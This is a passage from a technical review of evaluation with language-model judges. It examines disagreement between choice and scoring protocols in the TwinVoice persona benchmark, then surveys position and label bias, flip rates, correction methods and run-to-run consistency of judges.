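The standard error of the difference between two models is just under one point. The largest gap, between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, is about two points. If all four models were equally good, a gap at least that large between the highest and the lowest would appear about one time in six. So the choices give little reason to think that the four differ on average.

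This calculation treats each result as independent. But all the models answered the same items, which probably makes the true error of a difference between models smaller than calculated. The 1,187 narrative lines also come from only about 53 characters, and results for the same character may be correlated, which would make the error larger. Comparing the models item by item and grouping the lines by character would give a better estimate.

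The marks do separate some of the four models. The paper doesn't report how widely the marks vary, but for a given average, they vary most if every mark is a 1 or a 5. Even then, the difference of 0.15 between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-OSS-20B would have a standard error of only 0.033. The difference of 0.02 between GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, however, could easily be chance.

The exact reversal is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks, because one protocol separates the best and worst of the four models, while the other barely separates any of them. Two unrelated rankings of four models would also be exact opposites one time in 24 by chance.

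The agreement on the top model also calls for caution, because GPT-5-Chat leads Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.6 points on choices and 0.01 on marks, well within sampling error. The judge comes from the same family as GPT-5-Chat, so a preference for that family's style could also explain a lead this small. In the task without a judge, Claude Sonnet 4 led by 76.2% to 71.2%. Both protocols do suggest that these two models are ahead of DeepSeek-V3.

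#### Larger disagreements inside the parts

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5-14B have similar average choice accuracy because larger differences in the individual parts nearly cancel out. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy is 6.0 points lower than Qwen 2.5-14B's in the social part, but 4.0 higher in the interpersonal part and 3.4 higher in the narrative part.

The exact reversal of the bottom four doesn't occur in any single part. Of the six pairs those four models make, the protocols order four the same way in the social part, two in the interpersonal part and three in the narrative part. That is nine of 18, no better than chance. The protocols don't agree on the order of the top three in any single part either.

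The two ways of judging give the most clearly different results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the interpersonal part. The judge picked DeepSeek-V3's replies 52.7% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo's 40.1%, a gap of about nine standard errors. But their average marks were nearly equal, at 1.51 and 1.53. Sampling error can't explain why such a large gap on one measure disappears on the other.

One likely reason is that the marks are crowded at the bottom of the scale. Any mark above 1 is at least 2, so an average of 1.53 means that at least 47% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies got a 1. For DeepSeek-V3, the figure is at least 49%. When two poor replies both get a 1, their marks can't show which is better, but the judge can still pick one over a distractor and reject the other. The choice prompt's emphasis on style may be another reason. If DeepSeek-V3 copied people's style better than GPT-3.5-Turbo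 but got their opinions wrong as often, it would gain more on choices than on marks.

Scoring is sometimes more sensitive than choosing. In the narrative part, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score was 1.98 and GPT-OSS-20B's was 1.77, a difference of at least three standard errors if the items are independent. Their choice accuracies, 46.2% and 48.0%, were too close to tell apart.

Du and colleagues also calculated BLEU-1, which counts only single words, BERTScore, and METEOR, an overlap measure that allows synonyms. GPT-OSS-20B has the lowest average on all three. This fits its low marks better than its results on choices, where it ranks first among the bottom four models, but these measures are too weak on short replies to show which protocol is right.

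### High marks and low accuracy in the social part

Every model got its highest average mark (2.39 to 2.77) but its lowest choice accuracy (24.1% to 38.7%) in the social part. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-20B were all within about two standard errors of the 25% expected by chance. By this measure, their imitations were about as close to the real comment as a random stranger's reply.

Harder distractors could explain the low accuracy in the social part. Real people wrote all three distractors there, so a distractor may share the real comment's casual tone while the model's reply sounds polished. In the narrative part, a language model wrote the distractors under instructions not to sound like the target character. In the signal-detection model, the average advantage over a distractor is about 0.2 in the social part, compared with 0.75 and 0.8 in the other two parts.

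Results from the task without a judge, which uses the same distractors, partly support this explanation. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy at picking the real reply was 41% in the social part, 61% in the interpersonal part and 71% in the narrative part, and every model did worst on the social part. But the models had to recognise the person from earlier writing, without seeing a reference. They might do badly on the social part because 15 earlier comments give little information about someone, even if the distractors are quite unlike the real reply.

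Hard distractors can't explain the high marks, because the judge doesn't see them when it scores. The most obvious alternative is that GPT-5 is more lenient with Chinese microblog comments than with Telegram messages or lines from novels. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges gave identical content different marks out of 5 in different languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom. Trained reward models, which normally score a text without a reference, showed a similar pattern, with English lowest. The effect could be smaller in TwinVoice, where the judge has a real reply in the same language to compare with. The average mark is 2.61 in the social part and 1.55 in the interpersonal part, so language would have to shift the marks by about a point to explain the gap alone.

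Word overlap is another hint that the judge may be stricter in some parts. The average BLEU-1 score is 24.9 in the interpersonal part and 11.7 in the narrative part, yet the judge gives the interpersonal imitations lower marks. Stricter judging of Telegram messages would explain this, but so could the messages being short and built from common words.

Severity, in turn, can't explain the low choice accuracy, so the two explanations would have to be true together.

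A simpler possibility is that many social comments are predictable. One post in the data praises an actor's performance and long legs, and the real reply enthusiastically praises the legs too. A model that knows little about this user could still write an enthusiastic comment with the right opinion and get a 2 or a 3. Three other fans could easily do the same, so the imitation and the distractors would all be fairly close to the real comment. This alone would produce both high scores and low accuracy.

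Scoring the distractors with the same rubric would test this, but TwinVoice doesn't report those scores. If the strangers' comments also average around 2.6, predictable replies are enough to explain the low accuracy. If they average 1.5, the judge should have been able to tell them from the imitations, and we would need to look at the choice prompt instead. TwinVoice also doesn't report human marks for a sample from each part, which would show whether the judge's severity changes between parts.

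### The human check

Three expert annotators judged 50 items with each protocol, working independently and following the same instructions as the judge.

| Protocol | Measure | Judge and people | Between people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | Cohen's kappa | 0.646 | 0.673 |
| Score | Spearman's ρ | 0.591 | 0.605 |

In both rows, the judge agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5 can stand in for these annotators on these items. It doesn't show that choosing is more reliable than scoring, because a kappa of 0.646 and a correlation of 0.591 aren't comparable. It also doesn't show whether an average mark of 2.13 is right, because ρ doesn't measure how harshly the judge marks.

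The samples are also small. For one pair of raters and 50 items, the 95% interval is roughly 0.48 to 0.81 for a kappa of 0.646, and roughly 0.37 to 0.75 for a correlation of 0.591. Averaging over three annotators narrows these intervals somewhat, but they would still overlap heavily. If raters agree by chance 25% of the time, the gap between kappas of 0.646 and 0.673 amounts to one item in 50.

According to the annotators' instructions, all the content is in Chinese, so the check covers only the social part. Nobody compared the judge's decisions with people's on Telegram messages, where the two protocols disagree most, or with the reversed narrative prompt. The 50 items may also have been easier than usual. GPT-5-Chat picked the real reply in 60% of them, compared with 46.9% in the whole social part, a difference of nearly two standard errors.

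Agreement within each protocol also does not settle the main question, because the annotators judged different things in the two tasks. They followed guidelines to focus on "stylistic elements rather than factual content" when choosing, but had to identify the opinion first when scoring. People and the judge could therefore agree perfectly on both tasks and still prefer E in one and F in the other.

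A fair test would give the judge and the annotators the same definition of closeness for both tasks. The judge would score each of the four options separately, and the highest-scoring option would count as its choice. The researchers could then compare these choices and the judge's direct choices with the annotators' choices on the same items.

### Option order and repeated runs

Du and colleagues say they shuffled the options for the task in which a model picks the real reply, but they don't say whether they also shuffled them for the judge. If the imitation always had the same letter, any preference the judge had for or against that letter would raise or lower every model's accuracy. Suppose the judge can't separate the options on half of the social items and picks A on 40% of those instead of 25%. If the imitation were always option A, it would gain 7.5 points, more than the spread among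 the bottom four models in that part. All the models would gain, so their order might not change, but comparing their accuracy with 25% would be misleading. Du and colleagues promise to release the scripts for building the options, which should show how they placed the imitation.

TwinVoice sets the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. It reports no repeated judgements of the same item and no test of position bias, so it has no flip rate for either protocol. The abstract of a later version, which Du and colleagues published in 2026, doesn't mention such tests either. The scoring prompt also has a set order, with the marks listed from 5 down to 1 and the real reply before the imitation. Rerunning both prompts with their contents reordered would show how much of their disagreement comes from the order.

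## Position bias when candidates are compared

A judge that compares candidates may systematically prefer one because of its position in the prompt. This is called position bias. For two texts A and B, let p₁ be the probability that the judge picks A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability that it picks A when A comes second. The bias on that pair is p₁ − p₂, which is positive if the judge favours the first position and negative if it favours the second.

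Suppose a judge compares replies A and C from the lake example and picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% when A comes second. The position bias is 30 points. The judge also has a real preference for A, because A wins more than half the time in either position. An experimenter who used only one order would see 90% or 60% and couldn't tell how much of that rate was due to A's position.

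Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, make the separation exact with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of picking a text divided by the probability of picking its rival. In slightly simpler notation than theirs:

- log-odds when the text comes first = x + b
- log-odds when it comes second = x − b

Here x is the judge's preference for the text and b is its preference for whichever text comes first. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives x, and half the difference gives b. A single order gives only x + b or x − b, so it can't separate the two. In the example, the log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41, so x is 1.30 and b is 0.90. Without the bias, this judge would pick A 79% of the time, slightly more than the 75% average of the two orders.

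### Labels and random error

Prompts usually label the first text "A" and the second "B", so a judge that likes the letter A looks just like one that likes the first place. Random error can also change a verdict when the texts are swapped. Changing one thing at a time tells these causes apart:

| Reason for the verdict | Same prompt again | Texts swapped, labels left in place | Labels exchanged, texts left in place |
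| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real difference between the texts | Same text wins | Same text wins | Same text wins |
| Preference for a place | Same text wins | Other text wins | Same text wins |
| Preference for a label | Same text wins | Other text wins | Other text wins |
| Random error | Either | Either | Either |

*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) reports this kind of test on Jev and two similar commercial models, all of which return probabilities instead of text. Each model judged 1,500 pairs per task without a reference, with every pair shown in all four combinations of position and label. In each cell below, the first number is the advantage of coming first and the second is the advantage of the label B, both in percentage points of probability.

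| Task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Funnier text | −2.3, +3.9 | 0.0, −8.6 | +4.6, −1.5 |
| More helpful response | −2.3, −1.6 | −0.1, −4.7 | −4.4, −0.4 |
| Better summary | −6.1, −0.5 | 0.0, +8.2 | −0.4, −1.4 |

Clef Flash hardly responds to place but responds strongly to the letter, preferring A for jokes and B for summaries. An ordinary swap moves a text from first place with label A to second place with label B, so it measures the first number minus the second. For Clef Flash on jokes, this gives an apparent first-place advantage of 8.6 points that is entirely due to the label. For Jev on helpfulness, the two biases nearly cancel, so the swap shows only −0.7. A fair comparison doesn't require separating the biases, because showing each text once in first place as A and once in second place as B balances both. Separating them matters for explaining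 the bias or trying to remove it by renaming the options.

Random error is harder to rule out because it also raises the flip rate. If a judge ignores order but picks a given text with probability p on each call, two calls name different winners with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, use this limit as a test. Their four open-weight judges made 9,312 comparisons and named different winners after a swap on 55.4% of pairs, with Gemma 2 reaching 78.8%, and independent random error can't produce rates that high. If the judge may also declare a tie, and a change from a win to a tie counts as inconsistent, the limit rises to two thirds. When the flip rate is below the limit, an experimenter has to repeat identical prompts to find out how many flips would have happened without the swap.

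A judge with low average position bias can also flip its verdict on many pairs when the order is swapped. Suppose it picks the text shown first in both orders on 20% of pairs, and the text shown second in both orders on another 20%. The text shown first then wins exactly half of all comparisons, but the flip rate is 40%.

### Measurements on pairs

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's judgments agreed well with people's but showed position bias. The same year, Wang and colleagues showed that reordering responses could change the verdicts of GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Lin Shi and colleagues later compared 15 judges and found that the bias depended on the judge, the task and how far apart the candidates were in quality. *Reliability without Validity* puts the flip rates in this earlier work at 25% to 50%.

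None of the studies in the rest of this subsection describes giving its judge a reference. They also count inconsistency in different ways, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* introduced SAGE, a test that needs no human labels. Three small judges compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. A verdict counted as inconsistent if it didn't reverse exactly when the answers were swapped, so a change from a win to a tie counted too. The inconsistency rates were 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. Only Llama's rate is above the two-thirds limit, so it is the only one that establishes an effect of order by itself. In SAGE's main test, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. People were inconsistent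 on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the direction of the bias as well. Three judges compared summaries of news articles in both orders at temperature 0. The percentages in this table are shares of the pairs where order affected the verdict, not of all pairs:

| Judge | Pairs affected by order | First summary both times | Second summary both times | Other changes |
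| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 (26.8%) | 68 (47.9%) | 36 (25.4%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 (8.2%) | 273 (83.0%) | 29 (8.8%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 (0.1%) | 794 (87.4%) | 113 (12.4%) |

If all three judges saw all 1,000 pairs in the dataset, as seems likely, Haiku picked whichever summary came second in both orders on 79% of pairs, GPT-4o-mini on 27% and DeepSeek on 7%. The percentages in the table make GPT-4o-mini and Haiku look about equally biased, but order affected Haiku's verdict nearly three times as often.

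The same judge can show a very different position bias on another task. *Reliability without Validity* ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, and measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from 50%. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the difference was only 4.1 points, when its behavior on the summaries would have produced about 40. GPT-4o-mini's bias may even reverse direction between tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, although that is a small sample. A correction estimated on one task therefore can't be assumed to work on another.

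Newer and larger judges do better on average, but with plenty of exceptions. These are some of the MT-Bench results, with built-in reasoning switched off for the models marked with an asterisk:

| Judge | Distance of the first place's win rate from 50% |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini* | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4* | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2* | 9.4 |
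| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

GPT-5.4 was more biased than its smaller version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more biased than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the 16 judges with flip rates, the median rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by about 40%.

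Long texts seem especially difficult. Chen and colleagues counted how often a judge chose the same position after the candidates were swapped. GPT-5.2 did so 46.0% of the time on one set of long documents and 55.6% on another, while GPT-4o-mini did so 78.7% of the time on the first set. Subtle differences between candidates may cause similar trouble. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare responses containing advertisements, and the average inconsistency after a swap was 31.4%, with no judge below 24%.

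The best models available at the end of 2026 are newer than any of these judges. Low position bias on short chat answers is encouraging for a task like comparing replies to Nadia's friend, but the results for GPT-5.2 and Haiku are a reason to measure the bias again for each new task.

### Four or more options

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) provides the best test of position bias in lists with a strong judge. GPT-5.2 ranked five responses to each of 3,000 questions five times, without a reference and in a new random order each time. Across the 15,000 lists, the response in any given position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The correlation between a response's position in the prompt and its final rank was 0.047.

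Flips in opposite directions could cancel out in those averages, but the repeated rankings suggest there weren't many. Kendall's τ between two rankings of the same question averaged 0.776. If there were no ties, the judge put about 89% of pairs in the same order after the list was reshuffled. The responses came from five versions of one small model, including one without fine-tuning, so some comparisons may have been easy.

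This result is much better than GPT-5.2's flip rates on Chen and colleagues' long documents, but the texts, prompts and measures all differ, so the comparison doesn't show that lists are less prone to bias than pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found the most position bias when judges wrote a list directly, and less when they first compared the items in pairs. Lee and Son's test with a hundred options showed that position bias can be worse in very long lists.

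Pairwise comparisons can also create a position bias among four candidates if a program always lists them in the same order. Gondara and colleagues compared every pair of responses to a prompt once, showing the earlier-listed response first. The first response on the list was therefore always shown first, and the last was always shown second. A response's place on the list had almost nothing to do with its quality. But on prompts with four responses, where chance would give 25%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ended up selecting the last-listed one 44.6% of the time, and Nemotron 3 Nano selected the first-listed one 67.5% of the time.

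DeepSeek's bias on a single pair was modest, moving the average verdict by 0.33 towards the second response on a scale from −2 to 2. But a response that comes second in all three of its comparisons benefits three times, more often than its rivals do. Shuffling the order within each pair would have stopped the bias from repeatedly favoring the same responses.

### Possible causes

Judges seem to rely more on position when the texts are harder to tell apart. SAGE has an easy set, with answers from six models of very different ability, and a hard set, with six answers from the same model. Judges were about 200% more inconsistent on the hard set. The rise in flip rates on JudgeBench also fits this pattern.

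The judge's bias doesn't have to grow for this to happen. In the log-odds formula, a fixed b has less effect when x is large. With b = 1:

| Preference x | Picks the better text when it is first | Picks the better text when it is second | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (equally good) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 3 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

This explains when position matters but not why a judge prefers one position. Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference to how judges are trained and how they produce answers, but they don't test this. Differences between models give their explanation some support. When Gondara and colleagues gave three judges identical inputs, two leaned towards the second response and Nemotron leaned towards the first, so the texts alone can't explain the preference. None of these studies examined the models' internals to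 find its source.

A judge may also apply different criteria each time it compares a pair, which SAGE calls situational preference. Inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1% when judges wrote their own rubric first. This supports the idea, but most of the inconsistency remained.

Sometimes the bias appears only when the texts have certain features. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, judges that received two identical plain texts called every pair a tie. Order affected their verdicts when one text displayed something that looked like a citation. Gondara and colleagues also found that results on identical texts can differ from results on different ones. DeepSeek called 95.8% of identical pairs a tie but favoured the second position when the texts differed. Nemotron called only 42.3% of identical pairs a tie and usually preferred the first copy. Comparing a text with itself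 can therefore expose a strong bias, but a judge can pass the test just by detecting that the texts are the same.

### Whether a reference helps

No published study seems to have measured position bias on the same pairs with and without a reference. A reference should reduce the effect of position when it makes the difference between candidates clearer. If seeing Nadia's message raised a judge's x from 1 to 3 in the table above, the effect of position would fall from 38 points to 10 with b unchanged. The reference wouldn't help if two imitations were equally close to her message.

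Shi and colleagues come closest to testing this, because their judges saw every pair in both orders. If a judge flips, changing its choice when the order changes, one of its two choices is right and the other wrong. A judge with accuracy *a* can therefore flip on at most 2(1 − *a*) of the pairs. At the average accuracies given earlier, the flip rate is at most about 53% without a reference and 42% with the best prompt that used one, but the true rates could be anywhere below those limits.

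In the earlier rubric-order experiments, a reference didn't remove the bias. The same may well happen with candidates, so a reference can improve the judgement but doesn't replace balancing their order.

### What random order does

Suppose a judge sees an imitation of Nadia and three distractors. On 80% of calls, it decides by content and picks the imitation 60% of the time. On the other 20%, it picks whichever candidate is listed first.

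| Place of the imitation | Calculation | How often it wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always first | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 | 68% |
| Never first | 0.8 × 0.6 | 48% |
| Random | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × ¼ | 53% |

The imitation scores 20 points higher when it always comes first than when it never does. This can reverse a comparison between two models. If a weaker model wins only 40% of the decisions made by content, it still scores 52% when its imitations always come first, while the better model scores 48% when its imitations never do.

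Random placement removes that unfairness, but the stronger model still scores 53% instead of 60%, because a fifth of the calls are now guesses with a one-in-four chance of success. The weaker model would score 37%. The true 20-point gap between the models appears as 16 points, so an experimenter needs more items to detect it. If the share of position-driven calls is known, the experimenter can recover the true score: (0.53 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.60. In practice that share is an estimate, and it may differ between tasks.

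### Remedies

| Remedy | Calls to the judge | What it leaves uncorrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 1 per set of four | Accuracy still moves towards chance, and single verdicts still depend on order |
| Rotation through four places | 4 per set of four | Items on which the judge follows position every time |
| Swapping, with disagreement as a tie | 2 per pair, or 6 to compare a candidate with three distractors | Real preferences disappear into ties |
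| A position term in a statistical model | No extra calls if the orders already vary | Single verdicts, and bias that changes from pair to pair |

Rotation puts each reply in each of the four places once, and the reply with the most votes wins. In the example, if the judge's opinion of the content is stable and it lapses into picking the first option independently on each call, the reply it prefers on content is certain to get its vote when placed first and has an 80% chance of getting it in each of the other three orders. That reply almost always wins, and accuracy returns to 59.7%.

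The lapses may instead fall on the same difficult fifth of the items every time, so each reply on those items gets exactly one vote. Breaking the ties at random brings accuracy back to 53%, so voting doesn't improve it, but the experimenter now knows which items the judge couldn't decide.

Simple rotation keeps most neighbouring replies together. Reply B comes right after A in three of the four orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. The four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB avoid this, because each reply takes each place once and comes right after every other reply once.

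When a judge compares two texts, the usual method is to ask it in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This prevents a judge that always picks the first text from giving either one an advantage, but it can produce many ties. In *WARP* (2026), which used this rule to evaluate generated answers, Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with ties on 46% of comparisons, though some may have been real ties.

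Consider a judge that picks the first of two equally good texts 90% of the time. On a pair where it would pick the better text 73% of the time without any bias, it picks that text 96% of the time when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the outcomes are:

- the better text wins both times: 22%
- the worse text wins both times: 3%
- the verdicts conflict: 75%

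Counting each conflict as half a win gives the better text 60%, well below 73%. Awuni and colleagues point out that this weakens any real preference on the pairs that flip. Leaving out the conflicts gives the better text 88% of the remaining verdicts, and under the log-odds formula that figure doesn't depend on the bias. It is higher than 73% because a text has to win in both orders. But the remaining pairs are mostly clear ones, so they no longer represent the whole set.

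Ties do the most harm when one answer is better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested swapping on LLMBar, a benchmark where each pair has a clearly better response. Every judge's accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points (11.1 for GPT-4o) because the method discarded correct verdicts. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a variant to choose the best of several solutions, picking a winner at random when the two orders conflict. This gives the same average win rate as giving each solution half a point, but it adds noise to individual results.

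**Statistical correction.** Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, keep every verdict and estimate the position effect along with the quality of the texts. The core of their model is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = γ(s₁ − s₂) + b

P is the probability that the judge picks the first text, counting a tie as half. The quality scores of the first and second texts are s₁ and s₂. Each judge has its own b and its own γ, which measures how strongly the judge responds to differences in quality. Other terms account for length and whether a text comes from the judge's own model family.

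Many leaderboards combine several judges and give less weight, or none, to those with low sensitivity to quality differences (γ). Averaging the results from both orders makes the comparison fair to both texts, but Liu and colleagues show that position bias still makes the estimate of γ too low. For texts of nearly equal quality, the estimate equals the true value multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good texts minus the probability that it picks the second. The judge in the swapping example has D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its estimated γ is 36% of the true value.

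The test used 65,208 existing judgements from four datasets. On one dataset, the typical judge kept 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity when matched orders were averaged, so the loss is often small, but Llama 4 Scout kept only 54%. Adding a position term reduced the error in predicting new verdicts (the log loss) by 14% to 23%. On another dataset, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20 judges in sensitivity, so a rule that drops the bottom three would no longer exclude it.

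The correction also put GPT-4 ahead of claude-v1 on MT-Bench, as human votes do, but that is only one swap among six models. Scores from the position-adjusted model also predicted held-out human votes slightly more accurately, with log loss falling from 0.569 to 0.560, which is better evidence for the correction.

Statistical models such as OSCAR cannot recover information that a judge's verdicts don't contain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, picked the first response in more than 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs, and its adjusted sensitivity was zero. OSCAR also assumes that each judge has a single position effect within a dataset, which would be wrong for judges that respond to order only when one text shows citations. It corrects the scores of the models being compared, but not the verdicts on individual replies.

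Position bias is easier to correct for than most biases because the experimenter can swap the order of two answers without changing the answers themselves. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) warns that it isn't always possible to separate a judge's biases from real quality. For example, a long answer may win because the judge favors length or because the answer is better, and its length can't be changed without changing the answer.

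## Consistency across repeated runs

Swapping two replies tests whether a judge's verdict depends on something irrelevant. Sending exactly the same prompt again is a weaker test, but many judges fail it. Passing either test doesn't show that a judge is right. Suppose three judges each have to choose between two replies labelled "A" and "B":

| Judge | Same prompt again | Replies swapped | Right answer |
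| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "A" | Same verdict | Verdict flips every time | Half the time, if the order is balanced |
| Always picks the longer reply | Same verdict | Same verdict | Only when the longer reply is closer to the reference |
| Usually picks the closer reply, with random lapses | Sometimes changes | Sometimes changes | Most of the time |

The third judge may well be the most useful, even though it is the least consistent. Some real judges are like the first one, though less extreme. *Reliability without Validity* reports tests at temperature 0 in which Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 means perfect repetition. They also had the two largest position biases of the 21 judges.

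### Why the same prompt gets different answers

**Sampling.** A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature T changes the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a judge marking reply A gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 3 a probability of 40%. At temperature 1, two runs give different marks 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of a 4 rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 69%, and two runs differ 43% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, so it gives a 4 every time, even though a 3 had a probability of 40%.

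*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured how consistently a judge scored 30 responses, apparently without a reference. The judge scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The correlation between the average scores and the intended levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. The responses came from three widely separated levels, so their order could stay the same even with a lot of noise in the scores. Nadia's imitators may be much closer together.

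Hosted models often give varying output even at temperature 0, which should remove all variation. Computers round after each addition, so the way additions are grouped can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Providers process several users' requests together in a batch, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can affect how the software groups its additions. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities when the server is busier. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, who consider this the main reason nearly all hosted models give varying answers.

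These differences are tiny, and at temperature 0 they matter only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they barely affect probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. A judge that writes several hundred words of reasoning before its verdict may encounter many near-ties, and one different word can change the rest of the reasoning.

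Software can prevent this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving frameworks have begun to offer this option. But in a test in *LLM-42* (2026), throughput fell by 56% when a single request in a batch required it. This slowdown may be why providers rarely use the option outside debugging.

**Model updates.** A provider can also change the model behind a name. Sunkavalli checked for this in the essay study by having every judge mark the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, when the day changed and at the end. The checks showed that one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study when its provider withdrew access. They showed no silent change in the marks analysed, but the collection period was short.

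An update is more harmful than the other two causes because it can move every mark in the same direction. Marks shifted by up to 133 points out of 1,000 between named versions, and an unannounced update could have a similarly large effect. Sunkavalli calculated that marking the same 20 essays before and after a change would detect four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays to detect.

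### How often judges repeat themselves

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each using identical prompts and settings, with sampling on and no reference. The judges compared 761 pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, choosing one model or a tie, and classified summaries from SummaC as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles.

| Judge | Alpha over three runs, MT-Bench | Alpha over three runs, SummaC |
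| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 0.79 |

None of these values reaches the usual standard of 0.80. The alpha between different people on MT-Bench was 0.48, so Qwen3-32B's judgments across repeated runs agreed only slightly better than different people's judgments did.

Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the MT-Bench pairs. On the other 38.7%, either all three verdicts differed or one run differed from the other two, in which case two of the three possible comparisons between runs are disagreements. On average, two runs therefore disagree on between 26% and 39% of pairs, depending on how often all three verdicts differ.

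Hosted judges at temperature 0 were much steadier in a larger test. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) fixed the model version and ran four judges ten times on the same answers. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the reference was again a rival GPT-4 answer rather than a text to match. Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts on 4.9% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, while the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.13%.

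The disagreements came from a minority of comparisons. Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of all comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time. The product of these figures is the overall disagreement rate of 4.9%. For the other judges, two runs also disagreed 34% to 40% of the time on comparisons where the verdict changed at all, so the judges differed mainly in the share of comparisons on which their verdicts changed.

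These rates may be too low, because Ayyagari didn't stop the platform from returning stored answers to repeated prompts. This could partly explain Haiku's near-perfect record. The rival answer also came first every time, so a judge that always picked the first answer would have had a flip rate of zero.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* repeated each comparison more times, asking each of two small OpenAI judges to choose 50 times between two answers to each of 29 questions, again without a reference. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts went against its majority verdict on the same question. This is a different measure from Ayyagari's. If a judge splits 43 to 7, 14% of its verdicts are in the minority, but two runs disagree about 25% of the time.

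Most of the instability again came from certain questions. Fifteen had an average minority share of 23.6%, and the other 14 averaged 2.9%. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the overall share from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The experiment also randomised the answer order between trials, so position bias probably caused some of the instability.

The best evidence on judging with a reference shows even more consistent scores, although it comes from an easier task. *ListQA* (2026) asks models for lists of facts and calculates an F score, which requires a list of correct items to compare with. GPT-OSS-120B re-scored three models' answers five times at temperature 0.7, and between 86% and 90% of the 9,045 answers got the same score every time. Matching names against a list requires little judgment, so this doesn't show that the same judge would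 be as consistent when deciding whether a reply sounds like Nadia.

#### From verdicts to rankings

Variation in single verdicts mostly averages out over a benchmark. In *ListQA*, the models' overall scores changed by at most 0.0017 between runs, while the smallest gap between two models was 0.027. In Ayyagari's study, no judge's top-ranked model changed between runs. Gemini's top three and top five also contained the same models in every run.

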